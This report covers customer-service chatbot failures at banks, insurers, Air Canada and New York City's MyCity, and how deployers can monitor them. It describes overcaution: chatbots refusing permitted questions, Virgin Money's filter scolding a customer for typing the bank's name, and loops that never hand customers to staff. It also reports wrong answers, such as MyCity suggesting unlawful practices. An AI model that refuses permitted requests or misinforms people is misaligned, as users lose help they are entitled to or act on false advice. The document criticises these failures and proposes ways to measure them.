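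The CFPB describes people getting stuck in "doom loops" with companies' chat assistants. One customer expected a late fee because their credit card payment was due that day and the virtual assistant "kept sending me in circles". Another person had received a demand for a debt they said they did not owe, and the company's chat feature kept telling them to log in, although they had no account.

A loop like this has the same effect as an over-refusal, because any bank would allow its assistant to explain how to pay a bill. But the chatbot never says it is declining, so a bank that measures over-refusal by searching transcripts for "I can't help with that" would miss these cases.

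Loops can also create legal problems. Banks have to investigate certain disputes, and the CFPB warned that a chatbot may recognize a dispute only if the customer uses particular words. People with limited English are especially likely to use different ones. One customer contacted a chat service three times about a dispute that nobody had opened. The customer mentioned "agents", who may have been people working from a script, so software was not necessarily to blame.

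In most of these cases, the fault seems to be in the program's design, which gave customers no way out when the program did not recognize their request. It is hard to be more certain because the CFPB removed the companies' names from the complaints, which give only the customer's side and usually end before the company responds. The complaints it quotes date from 2020 to early 2023, so they mostly concern older technology, and there are too few of them to show how common loops were.

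A bank can still write a rule against them. For example, the assistant could offer to connect the customer to a member of staff after two failed attempts, or as soon as the customer asks. It should make this offer whether or not the customer has logged in.

### Erica's fixed answers

Erica, the assistant in Bank of America's mobile app, helps customers with accounts, payments and cards. It does not use a large language model to write its replies. According to American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people*, the software matches each request to one of more than 700 "intents", which are approved answers or procedures. If a customer asks to send Jorge $20 for lunch, Erica finds Jorge in the customer's contacts, fills in the payment and asks the customer to confirm it.

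If nothing matches, Erica suggests related topics or offers a live chat, a phone call or an appointment. The employee receives a transcript of the conversation, and the customer does not have to prove their identity again.

Hari Gopalkrishnan, Bank of America's chief technology and information officer, said a language model would be "overkill" for short requests and would make too many mistakes. He would not accept wrong answers even 2% of the time. Yet the bank's *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025) says that "more than 98% of users find the information they need", so up to a million of the nearly 50 million people who use its assistant, Erica, may not. The bank does not explain how it measured this, and it can be hard to tell a customer who gave up from one who was satisfied.

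These positions are consistent if the bank considers a wrong answer much worse than a missing one, which is reasonable when staff can supply it. Steven Ramirez, a consultant who otherwise praised the design, told American Banker that such a system is less flexible in unfamiliar situations.

Bank of America uses generative AI more freely in tools that employees use to serve customers than in tools that customers use directly. In July 2026, it added generative AI to EricaAssist, which gives more than 18,000 employees guidance in under three seconds while they serve customers (Bank of America, 2026). The employee can catch a mistake before the customer hears it, but only if there is time to check during the call.

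Brian Moynihan, the bank's chief executive, expects free-form AI to replace Erica one day, according to American Banker's *'The data has to be perfect'*. That would repeat the change Cass made to Tessa, from approved replies to generated ones. Erica's record with fixed answers would then be weak evidence of how its replacement would perform.

### Bank and insurer incidents in 2025 and 2026

Few well-documented incidents from these years involve a bank's or insurer's chatbot, and the ones described here mostly concern ordinary service rather than advice. *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’* (Hogg, January 2025) reports the clearest wrong refusal, by a British bank's chatbot.

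David Birch, a financial technology commentator, asked Virgin Money's chatbot how to merge two ISAs he held with the bank. The chatbot replied, "Please don't use words like that", and threatened to end the chat, according to International Business Times' *Virgin Money Forced to Apologize*. It had apparently treated the bank's own name as offensive language. The bank apologized and said it had already planned improvements to the chatbot. Latin Times' *Virgin Money Forced to Apologize* (2025) reported that the chatbot was an older one.

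The rule against abusive language was sensible, but the filter applied it to a word that many customers would type. Testing the filter on a few hundred real questions would almost certainly have exposed the problem. The prepared message made things worse by accusing a customer of bad language when he had asked about his savings.

Few customers with a similar problem can draw public attention to it, but some complain to Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which publishes its decisions. In *DRN-5841033*, a decision from early 2026, a Santander customer known as Mr W wanted his full credit card number but did not have the card with him. The chatbot did not help. He then rang the bank, hung up after about three and a half minutes with an automated phone system, and complained.

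The ombudsman did not uphold the complaint. A chatbot was unlikely to be able to give out a full card number, and Mr W could have found it by logging in to his account. The best reply would therefore have withheld the number and told him where to find it. Nobody can check whether the chatbot did this, because Santander had no record of the chat. The bank kept chats only if the customer had logged in first.

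Reaching a person does not always solve the problem either. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6111696*, a TSB customer asked a bot to turn off his text alerts. The bot did not understand, so four minutes later he asked for a live agent, and he reached one eight minutes after that. The agent then misunderstood and turned the alerts on, a failure that a count of successful handovers would miss.

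Another customer, who had a disability, complained that he could not reach a person at NatWest. The bank replied that he could call a named member of staff or its line for vulnerable customers. An ombudsman at the Financial Ombudsman Service provisionally sided with the customer in May 2024 (*DRN-4835349*). Such contacts are of little use if customers do not find them when the automated system fails.

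Handovers also need enough staff. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI*. Weeks later, after union pressure, the bank reversed the decision and admitted it had been wrong to call the jobs redundant, according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*. As far as the reports show, the bot had not given anyone improper advice, but the bank had misjudged how many staff it would still need after launching it.

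The public evidence on insurers consists mainly of general warnings. David Locke, who heads the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, told insurers that customers whose homes have just flooded need a person to listen to them (*Mid-crisis is ‘no time for a chatbot’, dispute authority warns*). His colleague Joanna Sims described automated claims systems in which one faulty rule, template or data field "produces hundreds of incorrect outcomes", often before anyone notices (*Claims automation can be ‘risk multiplier’*). A chatbot with a faulty instruction can repeat its mistake just as often, although the systems Sims described process claims rather than answer questions.

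### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to help business owners check the city's rules. The chatbot was therefore allowed to answer questions about those rules, but it answered many of them wrongly. When the news organizations The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024, it said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash. It also suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) notes that businesses would have broken the law by following such answers.

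The city kept the chatbot running, and Eric Adams, then the mayor, promised to fix it. Staff improved some answers and added a warning not to treat replies as legal or professional advice. They also appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer.

By 2025, New York City's chatbot was refusing questions it was meant to answer. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot had responded to questions about rubbish collection, business licences and cash assistance by saying that its knowledge was "limited to New York City government topics", although all three are city government topics. City staff had examined 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, and it had not answered 23 of them. Staff may have picked those 48 because they looked like problems, so 23 out of 48 can't be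 taken as the error rate for all questions.

Small changes in wording could determine whether someone got an answer. The chatbot gave a detailed reply to a question about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" but no useful reply when the question said "kid 5 year old". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also changed the outcome. The auditors pointed out that this could particularly disadvantage people who have learning disabilities or speak English as a second language. When they asked a question about business waste twice in identical words, the chatbot refused the first time and answered the second.

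The city and its auditors could not agree on how well the chatbot worked:

| Measure | City's figure | Auditors' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Over 95% | 84.8–92.7% |
| Negative feedback | About 2.25% | 71.4% |

The first disagreement is about which questions to count. The city divided by the number of prompts it had recorded, and the auditors by the number of questions people had asked. The city's count probably left out some questions that received no proper reply, which would hide the failures that a check for over-refusal should find. The city also left out answers its staff had marked as having "room for improvement".

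Both feedback figures come from the same 50 negative ratings. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but rated only 70 replies, 50 of them negatively. The auditors divided 50 by 70, while the city's approach divides 50 by the total number of questions, which counts every unrated reply as satisfactory. The auditors' figure probably overstates the problem, since annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating. Staff could have settled the question by grading a random sample of a few hundred conversations.

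The audit recommended structured testing to find such flaws. The city replied that it already did this, but the evidence it supplied was a one-page summary of a 2023 test. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by February 4, about 22 months after the first reports of unlawful advice.

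New York City's MyCity chatbot first misstated the law on subjects it was allowed to discuss. The city then added a warning, which did not correct the answers, and apparently tightened the topic restriction, which blocked legitimate questions. Its monitoring understated both problems. Liu and colleagues tested chatbots in three other American cities and found that they also failed many difficult questions, so New York's problems were probably not unique.

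### The Air Canada ruling

The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reports that a New York official promoting MyCity said "That can't happen to government" about a case in which an Air Canada chatbot had misinformed a passenger.

The passenger, Jake Moffatt, had used the chatbot on the airline's website in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

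In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this "a remarkable submission". It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, "whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot", and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

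The chatbot made a factual error on a permitted topic, so a restriction on advice would not have prevented it. The airline admitted that the wording was misleading and said it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

The ruling is a small-claims decision and does not bind courts elsewhere. It also leaves open whether a clear disclaimer would have changed the result, because Air Canada never produced the contract terms that it said protected it. Still, a bank whose assistant misstates a fund's charge should not expect to avoid blame by pointing to the correct figure on another page.

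### What public incidents cannot show

These cases became public for reasons that have little to do with how common such failures are. Maxwell posted about Tessa on social media, reporters tested MyCity, and Birch told his professional followers that a bank's chatbot had objected to the bank's name. Other cases became public because someone had a reason to sue, as Nippon Life and the state of Pennsylvania did.

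Most people whom an assistant wrongly refuses have no incident to report. A tenant who reads "I can't discuss legal matters" may close the window without knowing that the assistant's rules allowed an answer. Incorrect answers can also go unnoticed. An article on State of Digital Publishing describes people who drop the matter after an AI system wrongly tells them they have no legal claim, and "nobody ever finds out".

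Even a formal complaint may reveal little about how an error affected other customers. In *DRN-5671811*, a 2025 Financial Ombudsman Service decision, a Barclays customer had noticed an error in a script that staff read out on the phone. He believed it had been there for ten years and wanted to know how many people had heard it. The ombudsman could consider only his own case, and held that Barclays did not have to keep him or other customers informed about its review. An error in a chatbot's instructions could go undisclosed in the same way.

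According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*, people who take advice from a general-purpose assistant usually cannot take a complaint to the ombudsman, but Citizens Advice, a British charity, has reported a rise in complaints from people who sought financial advice from AI.

Public incidents can show that a kind of failure happens and sometimes why, but not how often it happens or which kind is more common. In the earlier example of a bank with 10,000 questions a month, the assistant wrongly refused 485 permitted questions and answered 30 forbidden ones. A newspaper would probably report only the 30. If the bank tightened its restriction after every bad headline, it could add hundreds of wrong refusals without hearing about any of them.

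### What to watch in operation

A deployer therefore has to look for failures itself, starting by regularly sampling refusals and answers. The sample of refusals should include conversations in which the user repeated a question, got the same menu twice or left without a useful reply. Otherwise it will miss the loops that bank customers described to the CFPB.

Forbidden answers are rare, so reviewers can find more of them by looking where they are likely to be. Suppose 500 of the bank's 9,245 answers follow a message such as "should I" or "what would you do", and these include 20 of the 30 forbidden answers. A reviewer who reads 250 of those 500 should find about ten, compared with about one in a random sample of 250 from the whole month. The reviewer still needs a smaller random sample of the other answers, which include the remaining ten. To estimate the monthly total, the bank should scale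 up the count from each sample separately and add the results.

Bank of America's chatbot for business clients handles about 43% of inquiries without a person, and the bank wants that share to rise. It could rise because the chatbot's answers improve or because clients give up trying to reach a person. Theodora Lau, a consultant, told American Banker that a quick but inaccurate answer can score well when a bank counts the calls it has avoided. Better measures include how many clients reach a member of staff when they ask for one, how long they wait, and how many contact the bank again about the same matter within a week.

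Deployers can also test an assistant with mystery shoppers, who know whether a question was permitted and whether the reply answered it. They can therefore find wrong refusals that customers would never report. For the Lending Standards Board's *Customer Outcomes in Digital Communication Journeys* (2025), mystery shoppers tried the web chats of ten British banks and lenders in 190 customer journeys.

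Staff should treat each complaint as a possible sign of a wider fault. After the complaint about snacks, for example, NEDA could have tested Tessa with a hundred questions about food and weight. Staff also need the transcript and a record of the model, instructions and filters in use that day. The deployer therefore has to keep some chats from people who have not logged in, which Santander did not do. These records can contain sensitive financial or medical details, so the deployer has to protect them and delete them when the law requires.

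The deployer should repeat its tests whenever the model, the system prompt, a filter or the source documents change. MyCity's staff kept updating its underlying data, which the auditors thought might explain some of its inconsistency. The deployer should also ask each question several times. If an assistant refuses a permitted question 30% of the time, a single attempt has a 70% chance of missing the problem, while five independent attempts have a 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, chance of revealing it. The tests should also vary spelling, word order and irrelevant details, since adding normal laboratory results made ChatGPT Health's crisis banner disappear.

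When a vendor runs the assistant, the deployer can protect itself with a few steps:

1. Write into the contract that the vendor must give notice, and get approval, before it changes how the assistant produces replies.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same questions and grade them against the same handling contracts.
3. Give the new version to a small share of users first, and read more of its conversations than usual.
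4. Keep the old version ready so that staff can switch back.

Someone also needs the authority to turn the assistant off, and users need somewhere else to go when that happens. NEDA shut Tessa down within a day, but it was already closing its helpline. A bank that plans to send customers to its call centre should check that the centre could handle the extra calls.
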